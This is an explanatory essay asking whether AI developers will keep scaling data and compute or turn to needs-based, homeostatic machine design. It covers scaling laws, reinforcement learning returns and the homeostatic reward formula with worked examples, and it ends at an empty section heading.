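# Will AI developers keep scaling data and compute, or turn to building systems around needs?

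## What scaling and needs-based design mean

Many of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people use for writing, programming and answering questions are large language models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then produce text. Developers have improved these models chiefly by scaling, which means increasing the size of the model, the data it learns from and the amount of calculation, or compute, they use for it, while keeping the basic method largely the same. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers.

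Needs-based design is modelled on animals. An animal has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and water within limits, and much of its behaviour serves that end. Some researchers propose building machines that likewise have to keep internal quantities within a range, and whose behaviour depends on how well they are doing so.

In February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Soheil Human and Ryan Watkins wrote in *Needs and Artificial Intelligence* that they expected the success of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) and very large language models to keep developers "adding more data and harnessing more powerful computing resources". They also expected other pressures to lead developers to use needs as a tool for building more useful systems. Soheil Human works in Vienna on information systems and philosophy, and Ryan Watkins is at George Washington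 University. Their forecast about data and compute is a single sentence without figures, and they gave no date or probability for either forecast.

They were thinking mainly of people's needs. The position paper *AGI Needs Hunger* (2026) makes a bolder claim about the needs of the machine itself. It argues that current systems optimise objectives that people set from outside, with no internal pressure to persist or adapt, and that artificial general intelligence will require something like an animal's dependence on energy. Developers could ignore this claim even if it were true. Together with the expectation about scaling, it raises the questions of whether developers will keep adding data and compute, and whether machines with needs of their own will also become more common.

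### How developers make a large language model

A language model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest models have many billions of them. Developers set these numbers in stages.

Pretraining is the longest-established stage. Developers cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. They compare the prediction with the actual next token and adjust every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token, and for years developers could get more data simply by collecting more text. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) attributes the models' competence at so many language tasks to this exposure to many registers of human communication.

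A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that reads ten trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the compute. Developers can estimate how much the extra compute will improve a model by using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or compute.

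A pretrained model continues text, but the continuation may not answer a question well. Developers therefore train the model further with reinforcement learning (RL), usually after some training on example answers. In RL, the model produces an output and receives a score, and its parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from the preferences of human annotators, or from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. The data at this stage are tasks and judgements rather than text to imitate. Much of the compute is used to generate the model's attempts, often many for each task, so developers can use more compute in RL without finding more human writing.

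Once people start to use the model, its parameters normally stay fixed, but running it still takes compute. Each token of output takes roughly two FLOP per parameter. A reply of 1,000 tokens from the model above takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the same reply after 50,000 tokens of written-out reasoning takes about fifty times as much. This is called inference compute, and using more of it can improve a trained model's answers. The only data added at this stage are the user's question and any documents or search results that come with it.

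All of this counts as scaling so long as the basic method survives. This broad definition makes the first part of the forecast easier to satisfy, since a developer who stops enlarging pretraining runs and moves the money into RL is still scaling. A change in where the data come from is harder to classify. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods which use ever more computation tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In remarks that *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* quotes, he described language models as a use of massive computation that is also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and wondered whether systems that get their data from experience would supersede them. A system that learns from experience needs some way to tell good experience from bad. Designers usually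 specify a reward for this, but they could also use needs.

### A need, in a robot with a battery

For example, a delivery robot in an office building might have to keep its battery between 20% and 90%, because it may stop in a corridor below 20% and its cells age faster above 90%. The charge is an internal variable, and the band from 20% to 90% is its set point, which can be a range or a single value. Together they make a need, provided that a shortfall changes what the robot does. The need is satisfied at 60%, while at 15% the charge is five percentage points short.

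Biologists call this kind of regulation homeostasis, which *Need is All You Need* (2022) defines for living things as keeping internal body states "within a range compatible with life". In their survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), Moerland, Broekens and Jonker compare a robot's energy level to blood sugar in people, and mechanical damage to pain. The energy level drops a little with every action and rises when the robot reaches a source of power, and a deficit produces the counterpart of hunger. A robot may thus have several needs at once, and its drive is a single number that measures how far they all are from their set points.

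A need differs from a goal because it is never permanently met. The goal "take the parcel to room 12" describes a state of the world outside the robot and ends when the parcel arrives. The robot's need for charge continues, because its battery starts to drain again as soon as it leaves the dock. Needs also create and cancel goals. At 15% charge, the robot adopts the goal of reaching a charger, and at 80% it drops that goal. This switching is a large part of the engineering appeal of needs, and Moerland and colleagues call homeostatic variables a good way to get it naturally.

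A reward is a number that a learning algorithm receives after an action and uses to adjust later behaviour. A robot with a fixed program can have a need without a reward, because its battery has a charge whether or not the robot is learning. Suppose engineers give a learning robot ten points each time it docks. The reward is then the same at 85% charge as at 15%, and the robot may learn to roll on and off the charger all day. If they instead reward it for reducing the gap, docking at 85% gives it no points. Homeostatic reinforcement learning uses this second kind of reward.

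Mathematically, though, adding needs to RL is a modest change. Moerland and colleagues point out that the internal variables have to be part of the state, the description of the situation from which an RL agent learns, and that ordinary RL with a wholly external reward is a special case of their scheme. An engineer can write the robot's need as an ordinary RL problem, with the battery's charge among the inputs and a reward computed from it. The claim that needs give a machine something RL cannot therefore requires experimental evidence, because the formalism alone does not show it.

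A hard-coded rule might send the robot to dock A whenever its charge is below 20%. This usually keeps the battery in range just as well as a need would, but it fails when a trolley blocks dock A, because the rule gives the robot no other option. A need specifies only the condition to restore, so the robot can look for dock B, slow down to save power or hand the parcel to another robot, as far as its abilities allow. Human and Watkins make the same distinction for people between needs and "satisfiers": nutrition is a need, and bread, pizza or rice may satisfy it. Dock A is a satisfier in this sense. The robot can also weigh a need against other goals. With ten metres left to the door, it can put the delivery first if its charge is one point below the range, but should not if it is fifteen points below.

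A robot with enough rules could behave as if it had needs, so behaviour alone will not always show which design it has. A household vacuum cleaner that returns to its base when its charge falls to a fixed level is following a rule. A needs-based robot has a motivational architecture, an explicit component that tracks needs and uses them to select goals and actions.

### The machine's needs and people's needs

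AI researchers also use "need" to mean the needs of the people a system serves. *Open-Set Living Need Prediction with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses a language model to predict what users of a local services platform need. It then refines the predictions using Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, a psychological ranking that runs from bodily needs up to self-development, because some raw predictions, such as "eating a McDonald's burger", name a specific action instead of the need behind it. The system predicts needs such as hunger in its customers, but the model has no internal supply of its own that can run low.

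*Need is All You Need* describes the opposite arrangement, in which the need is the program's own. Its design places a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, in "a needful and vulnerable relation" to the objects it sorts.

Human and Watkins call AI built to serve people's needs "needs-aware AI". They define a need as a necessity for the well-being or well-functioning of a system, which is broad enough to include a machine. Their October 2022 article in *AI and Ethics* lists machines among the things whose needs may emerge when people and AI work together, but a footnote keeps the focus on human needs. They use "needs-based" for systems that put needs at the centre of design and use, at the opposite end of a scale from "needs-blind" systems. Their forecast could therefore come true in full even if no machine acquired needs. A companion editorial, *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*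 (Watkins and Human, 2022), distinguishes what people need from what they want. They argue that an AI that determines and ranks a patient's needs has substantially more power than one that only offers options for care.

Titles don't reliably show which sense a researcher intends. *Toward Needs-Conscious Design* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2025) is about AI that helps people communicate with one another. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that designing for users' needs takes more than optimising a model's capabilities, and calls for attention to how people make sense of these systems and form relationships with them. A developer could do all of this with a scaled model that has no needs of its own.

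A model's writing is no better a guide to whether it has needs. People write to meet their needs, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* notes that models trained on this text reflect those needs indirectly. It adds that readers tend to take the models' output as serving needs too. A chatbot that writes that it is hungry is reproducing a sentence that people write. Evidence of a need would be a variable that can fall below the level the system requires, and behaviour that changes when it does.

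### Machines with needs before deep learning

Machines with built-in needs are older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist William Ross Ashby built the homeostat, four linked electrical units, each with a pointer that had to stay near its centre. When a disturbance pushed a pointer past its limit, a switch kept changing the unit's connections at random until the whole device settled. *Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional artificial intelligence* (Sarosiek, 2024) traces how the idea developed from there. Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the quantities a system must keep in bounds, the machine's equivalent of body temperature or blood pressure. In the same decade Grey Walter built wheeled "tortoises" that used simple feedback to find their way to light and around obstacles. The homeostat could only settle itself,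 but the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner connected needs to planning and action in his Psi theory, whose simulated agents need energy, water, company, certainty and competence. Unmet needs compete to set the agent's current motive, and they alter how carefully it plans. Around the same time, as Moerland and colleagues record, Gadanho and Hallam (1998) gave a learning robot internal variables for hunger, pain, restlessness and temperature. The version most people have met is in *The Sims*, the computer game of 2000, in which each character has meters for needs such as hunger, energy, hygiene and fun. The meters run down with time, objects in the house signal how much they would refill each one, and a character left alone picks from the objects that best meet its current needs.

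### Replacement, addition or niche

If the question has no date or threshold, almost any state of the field could count as a partial success for needs-based design. Three outcomes are distinct enough to look for.

Replacement means that needs-based design displaces scaling. The evidence would be a leading developer's main model that gets its performance from a mechanism of needs, matches the best scaled models on the same tests, and takes much less data and compute to train. A fall in spending on compute would not be enough, since a shortage of money or chips, or a new law, could also cause it. The failure of scaling would not be enough either, since developers might turn to a method unrelated to needs.

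Addition means needs become part of scaled systems. The sign of this would be a motivational architecture inside a widely used large model, or inside the software that runs it as an agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps), together with a test in which removing that architecture makes results worse. This outcome is the easiest to claim wrongly, because large systems already regulate many internal quantities. Software that summarises a conversation when the model's working memory is nearly full keeps a variable in range, but it has only one fixed response, like the robot that can go only to dock A. A cap on the number of tokens an agent may use is also a rule. It would begin to look like a need if the agent could replenish its token budget, and if a low budget changed which tasks it took on and how it did them.

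Niche means that needs stay in specialized uses, such as games, companion robots and laboratory simulations, while general-purpose models ship without them. Needs-based design is already niche, as in *The Sims*, so another game or pet robot with need meters adds very little evidence. The absence of needs from today's large models is also weak evidence, because addition could still come later. It is stronger evidence if developers have tried needs in large models and dropped them than if nobody has tried.

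## Why predictable returns keep developers adding data and compute

A developer can estimate fairly closely how well a large model will predict text before paying to train it. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, writes that forecasts this precise are unusual in the history of software. These forecasts are the main theoretical reason to expect more scaling, because a company can justify a purchase more easily when it can forecast the result.

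### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the scaling law for pretraining its best-known form:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0, while a model with a loss of 2 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 13.5%.

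N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants, which researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to their losses. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/Nᵃ is the extra error from using a limited number of parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text. Both terms shrink as N and D grow, at rates set by the exponents a and b. With an exponent of 0.35, a tenfold increase in N or D divides the corresponding term by about 2.2.

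Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had found simpler patterns of the same kind in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased size, data or compute, as long as the other two weren't limiting the model. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. Changing the network's shape, for example by making it deeper and narrower, made little difference. The practical lesson for developers was to enlarge the network and not spend too long on its proportions.

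Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using most new compute to make models larger. They advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers did roughly this with OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion. Both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers normally lower it over a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, which made training on less text look worse than it was. To test their recommendation, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with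 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute budget as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, and did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

The constants in the Chinchilla formula turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the published exponents added further error. The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The new constants give about 20, which agrees with the other two methods Hoffmann's team used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*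 (2025) perturbed the analysis in several ways and found that the practical guidance still applied.

Developers don't always follow that ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users may prefer to train a smaller model on far more text, because each reply then costs less.

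### A hundred times the compute

With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and b = 0.3658), anyone can calculate the predicted loss for a model of Chinchilla's size, then for models with ten and a hundred times as many parameters and tokens. Compute grows with parameters times tokens, so each step takes a hundred times as much compute as the last.

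| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Error from limited size | Error from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.088, or about 4%. This raises the probability the model typically gives the right token from 13.9% to 15.2%, and the ceiling set by E is 16.2%. Small gains multiply over a passage, so the larger model would give a typical passage of 100 tokens a probability more than 6,000 times as high as the smaller one would. The second hundredfold increase lowers the loss by only 0.039.

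Increasing model size alone could not have produced the loss in the second row. With 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss would never fall below 1.892, however large the model. A model with 700 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens achieves a lower loss.

These figures are a better guide to the shape of the curve than to values at three decimal places. The models used for the fit had at most about 16 billion parameters, so the second row describes a model more than 40 times as large as any of them. The standard error of E alone is 0.03, about a third of the gain from the first step.

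### From the formula to the budget

Predictable returns encourage scaling most directly by lowering the risk of an expensive training run. Developers can usually afford to train a model at the largest scale only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, so a mistake in its design is costly. Bowman describes how OpenAI forecast a key measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together took about 0.1% of the resources of the final one. A team that can make such forecasts can ask for many millions of dollars with some confidence that the result will be useful.

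The evidence for this connection is mostly testimony. Bowman, who worked at New York University and the AI developer Anthropic, calls scaling laws a major driver of investment. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) reports that Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, two prominent leaders of AI companies, credit the laws with leading them to the current approach. Amodei also co-authored the 2020 paper, so he is not a neutral judge of its importance. But the argument depends only on developers believing in the laws, and their own statements are reasonable evidence that they do.

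Linking lower loss to higher revenue is harder. Forethought suggests that financial returns may grow much faster than technical measures of quality. For example, if an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. A customer might pay for the second agent but have no use for the first. Establishing whether real markets behave like this would take empirical evidence beyond the scaling law.

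Developers also benefit from selling one model for many purposes, because they can spread the cost of one training run over translators, programmers and call centres. People can pose almost any intellectual task in text, so a model that predicts text better tends to get better at many things at once. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on many kinds of task. According to Bowman, the designs of OpenAI's first three GPT models hardly differed, although GPT-3 took about 20,000 times as much compute as the original.

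This argument is strongest for pretraining. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but not all of its other abilities. A developer that moves spending from pretraining to RL may therefore have to obtain separate training tasks for each market, which would make the investment less attractive.

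Rivalry could push spending up further. If returns are predictable, a company can estimate how far behind it will fall if it stands still while a competitor scales. Forethought adds that if financial returns grow more than proportionally to the resources a company invests, we should expect a few companies to each invest as much as they can. The industry fits that description fairly well, but it would look the same if each company simply expected a profit and ignored the others. Competition would also push developers to copy a cheaper design, needs-based or otherwise, if one of them got equal results from it.

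### The hardware lottery

Chips and software favour some methods over others. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, uses the title phrase to describe an idea winning because it suits the available tools, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the many matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Graphics processors (GPUs), which manufacturers had built for video games and animation, happened to be good at them. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images. A year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

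Chip designers have since tuned their products to neural networks, which makes other ideas more expensive to try. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a computer vision design meant to cope better with rotated objects. Barham and Isard found in 2019 that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips specialised for matrix multiplication. A new chip took two to three years and typically $30–80 million to develop at the time, so researchers with an unproven idea could rarely order their own. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, an alternative to the usual token-by-token way of generating text. It warns that chips optimised for Transformers could lead developers to neglect text diffusion even if it were better in the long run.

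Capsule networks show that the penalty exists, but not that they would have won on hardware that suited them better. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model what would have happened. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also shape hardware, because writing algorithms for coming chips before they are widely available creates a market for those chips.

Existing chips suit homeostatic RL agents well, which weakens the hardware argument against needs-based design. Such an agent has a few extra inputs and a reward computed from them, and its training consists of much the same matrix multiplication as any other RL. The chips would suit it less if the design also required something unusual, such as a network that keeps rewiring itself for as long as it is in use.

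### The bitter lesson

Developers can also cite history to justify scaling. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws on 70 years of AI research and attributes the success of general methods to the falling cost of computation. Building human knowledge into a system tempts researchers because it helps at first, but the benefit levels off, while search and learning keep improving as computers do.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Chess researchers had spent years encoding how people understand positions, but in 1997 a program relying on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go followed the same pattern some 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human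 vocal tract. These four fields are important, but Sutton picked them to illustrate the lesson. He doesn't count the general methods that used a great deal of computation and led nowhere, which we would need to know to judge how reliable the pattern is.

Many people have read the essay as a case for scaling language models, but Sutton doubts that these models are a good example of its argument. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), that they scale with computation only "up to the limits of the Internet". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of a knowledge-based method losing to a more scalable one.

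The underlying disagreement is about goals. Sutton argued that a language model has no goal in the world, so in ordinary use it gets no signal about whether what it did was right. Patel replied that reinforcement learning gives it one, and pointed to models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that a mathematical proof is calculation, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. Patel also suggested that most future compute could go into learning from experience, with a language model as the starting point. Sutton accepted that this is possible in principle, but said that researchers who start from human knowledge have in practice failed to move beyond it.

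How far this supports building systems around needs depends on how designers build the needs. Sutton wants agents that learn from reward, and he told Patel that the reward can be anything, which for a squirrel might involve getting nuts. A robot's reward could be based on a shortage of energy, and everything else could be left to learning. But in the essay he warns against building our own theories of the mind into machines, and a fixed list of psychological needs, like the one in Dörner's Psi theory, is such a theory. By this standard, a robot with one need and a powerful learning algorithm looks more promising than one with an elaborate hand-made system of motives. Sutton also called the lesson an observation about one period of history that need not hold for the next 70 years.

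### Where returns could run short

"Diminishing returns" to scaling can mean the shrinking gains that the formula already predicts, or returns that are worse than the known curve predicts. The short note *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* reserves the term for the second. With the formula's re-estimated constants, the part of the loss above E halves for roughly every fiftyfold increase in compute. Forethought uses the 2020 curves, on which halving the total loss takes about a million times the compute, and describes the laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. A small improvement from a very expensive new model may therefore be what the formula predicts, in which case it is not evidence that scaling has stopped working.

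Better algorithms partly offset the growing need for compute. Forethought cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that developers have increased training compute about fourfold a year, while algorithmic improvements have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. These improvements reduce the compute needed to reach every point on the curve, but they don't make the curve steeper. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that the penalty for dividing resources badly between model size and data grows as training runs get larger.

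The supply of human text is a different kind of limit. By Chinchilla's rule, each hundredfold increase in compute needs ten times as much text, and Hoffmann and colleagues expected in 2022 that larger, high-quality datasets would play a key role in further scaling. People have written a finite amount, and some of it is private or of little use for training. If text ran short, developers could still lower the loss for a while by making models larger. But if the training text stayed at 14 trillion tokens, enlarging the 700-billion-parameter model without limit could lower its loss only from 1.886 to about 1.850. The formula behind these figures assumes that most of the text is new to the model, so it cannot be used to estimate how much training on the same text again would help.

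One response is synthetic data, meaning text written by models. Cheng and colleagues tested a common version, in which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions to mathematics problems and smaller models trained on 40,000 selected examples. Gemma got worse at everything they tested outside mathematics. Qwen3-14B also got worse in many areas, but it improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, and it beat the versions trained with RL on a set of difficult science questions. The researchers suggest that it could learn more from Qwen3-32B because the two models belong to the same family. So synthetic data can pass on skills, but the side effects depend on which model writes the data and which one trains on it. An experiment with 40,000 examples is weak evidence about whether synthetic text could replace trillions of tokens in pretraining.

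Loss is also an imperfect guide to usefulness. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-analysed existing data on how well losses at small scale predict performance on particular tasks at larger scale. Performance closely followed a linear scaling law, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could reverse the trend. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), average performance over many tasks improves smoothly, while performance on a single task may improve, level off or get worse. Bowman compares investing in a larger model to buying a "mystery box", since the developer can count on new abilities without knowing which ones.

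Loss tracks capability more closely when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that, under this condition, loss corresponds to capability across changes in size, architecture and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Developers who look for new data because text is in short supply no longer meet that condition. Investors may still tolerate unreliable forecasts for individual tasks, because a general-purpose model earns money across many tasks and the average across them is fairly smooth.

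### Returns to reinforcement learning and inference compute

RL offers a way around the shortage of text. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for an hour) to test whether RL's returns are predictable too. In most of their runs, a model with eight billion parameters worked repeatedly through about 53,000 mathematics problems.

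Performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off towards a ceiling. In the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000, and the results stayed close to the prediction. This is much weaker than the evidence for pretraining, because the prediction covered only a single doubling of compute, while developers have extrapolated pretraining results over a factor of a thousand or more.

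The ceiling also makes RL a different investment from pretraining. With ScaleRL, the team's best recipe, the ceiling was a pass rate of about 61% on held-out problems from the same set, however long training went on. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and a larger model had a higher ceiling. A developer that reaches a ceiling can therefore look for a better recipe or enlarge the model. Either way it is still scaling, and enlarging the model renews the demand for pretraining compute.

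Cheng and colleagues fitted curves of this kind to their own runs in 2026 and found that the curves' reliability depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. They also counted the distinct strategies Qwen used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. After RL, the average fell from 3.24 strategies per question to 2.66. About 13% of the answers after RL used a strategy that had not appeared among the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though a larger sample of the original model's answers might have included some of those strategies. If RL mostly makes a model choose better among approaches it already has, its returns will depend on what pretraining supplied.

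The same experiments show how much extra inference compute helps. The simplest way to use more of it is to let a model attempt a problem many times. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, the RL-trained Qwen succeeded 9.9% of the time with one attempt. With 1,024 attempts, it found at least one correct answer to 51.0% of the problems. The original model went from 3.8% to 34.0%. A thousandfold increase in computation thus raised the RL-trained model's success rate about fivefold, and only for users who can recognise a correct answer among the 1,024. Programmers often can, by running tests, but someone asking for business advice usually can't.

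On many other tasks, especially in mathematics, RL raised the success rate when the model was allowed one attempt but lowered it when the model was allowed 1,024. Part of the gain on these tasks comes from solving on the first try problems that the original model could already solve once in several hundred tries. In such cases RL partly replaces inference compute, so a developer cannot simply add the gains from the two.

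The other way to use more compute on an answer is to have the model reason for longer. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published charts in which accuracy on competition mathematics rose in a nearly straight line as compute increased. Forethought points out that the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy took several times as much compute as the one before. Inference compute therefore extends scaling with returns much like those of pretraining, but the developer can choose how much to use on each question and charge the customer for it.

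### A predictable method may still be inferior

A scaling law compares larger and smaller versions of one method. It contains no information about other methods, so a developer can get steady, predictable returns from an inferior one. This happened with the 2020 scaling curves. They were accurate enough for developers to plan around, and models built according to them did improve, but Chinchilla showed that the same compute could produce a better model with a different balance of model size and training text. RL provides an even clearer case. Khatri and colleagues found that both ScaleRL and a recipe published by the Chinese developer MiniMax followed their predicted curves closely, but ScaleRL performed better.

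Comparisons across model generations support the same conclusion, but less clearly. The blog post *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, summarising a later essay by Hooker, notes that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Something besides model size must explain this, but it may be more and better training data, which would support a different form of scaling.

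Forethought sees the inefficiency of current models as a hint that a better method exists. People become generally intelligent without reading the whole internet, so some learning system can do much more with less text. If researchers found one, they could run it in the data centres built for scaling, and models might become much more capable. People have needs, but they also have bodies, childhoods and an evolutionary history, and their efficiency alone doesn't show which of these matters.

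This uncertainty helps explain why a company that can afford one very large run has good reason to prefer a method whose scaling curve it knows, even if it suspects that a better one exists. Supporters of needs-based design would have to show how their own method's performance improves with compute. One successful small experiment would not be enough, because Khatri and colleagues found that methods which lead at low compute can fall behind at high compute. A useful test would be to train a system with needs and an otherwise identical system without them at several levels of compute, and measure whether the gap between them grows or closes.

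## How a need is built into a machine, and what it is meant to add

To build a need into a machine, an engineer has to turn it into numbers that a learning algorithm can use. The usual method comes from neuroscience. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) wanted to explain how animals learn to look after their bodies. Older theories held that an animal responds to a deficit with a correction, such as eating, but they didn't explain how it learns to find food in a complicated world. Reinforcement learning explained how an animal could learn from rewards, but not why food is rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin joined the two by defining reward as movement towards the body's set points.

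### From an internal state to a reward

The method starts from a list of internal variables, such as glucose, temperature and water. Each has a current level, h, and a set point, h*. The gap between them, |h* − h|, is positive whether the level is too low or too high. If the set point is a range, like the delivery robot's 20% to 90%, an engineer can measure the gap from the nearest edge. The drive combines the gaps into one number:

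D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The symbol Σ means a sum over all the needs, and the designer chooses the exponents n and m. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it, so any action that lowers the drive earns a positive reward.

When there is only one need, and n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the gap. Suppose a portion of food raises the internal level by 20.

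| Deficit before eating | Drive before | Gap after eating | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,600 | 20 too little | 400 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 400 | none | 0 | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 too much | 100 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 too much | 400 | −400 |

The same food is worth three times as much at a deficit of 40 as at a deficit of 20. An agent that starts 40 below its set point gains from the first two portions and loses from the third. Satiation follows from this arithmetic, so nobody has to write a separate rule for when the agent should stop.

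Simpler schemes calculate reward by multiplying the size of a meal by the level of hunger, so a bigger meal is always better. Under the drive formula, an agent with a deficit of 20 gets a reward of 400 from a portion of 20, nothing from a portion of 40, and −1,200 from a portion of 60. Keramati and Gutkin list this rise and fall in reward among the predictions that experimenters could test on animals.

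Keramati and Gutkin require the exponents to satisfy n > m > 1. If both were 2, the drive for a single need would just be the gap, and the food would earn 20 at either deficit. The agent would still stop at its set point, but hunger would not make food more valuable. With n = 4 and m = 2, the agent is also cautious. At a deficit of 40, a guaranteed portion of 20 earns 1,200, while a coin toss between nothing and a portion of 40 earns 800 on average. With both exponents at 2, the two options would be worth the same.

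When an agent has several needs, each affects the value of satisfying the others. Suppose the agent is 40 short of food and 60 short of water, and a drink raises its water level by 20. The drink earns a reward of about 1,677 and the meal only 317, so the agent drinks first. The meal would have earned 1,200 if the agent had not been thirsty. Needs compete in a similar way in animals. Hunger, for example, inhibits sexual behaviour. In the model, this effect requires m to be larger than 1, because if m were 1, the drives would just be added together and thirst would not change the value of food.

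The delivery robot can't gain reward under this formula by repeatedly rolling on and off its charger, because it loses as much reward when it leaves as it gains when it returns. Over any series of actions, its total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end.

An agent that eats today would therefore score the same as one that starves for a month and then eats. Discounting, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, solves this problem by multiplying a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, an agent with a deficit of 40 that eats two portions straight away earns 1,200 + 0.9 × 400 = 1,560. If it waits one step before starting, it earns 1,404.

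Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps the discounted sum of drives as low as possible. In discrete steps, the proof takes one line of algebra. The total discounted reward equals

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. The agent can't change D₀, so it can only increase its total by lowering the later drives. For this kind of agent, seeking reward and keeping its body stable are therefore the same task.

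### Levels that fall, and needs that lie ahead

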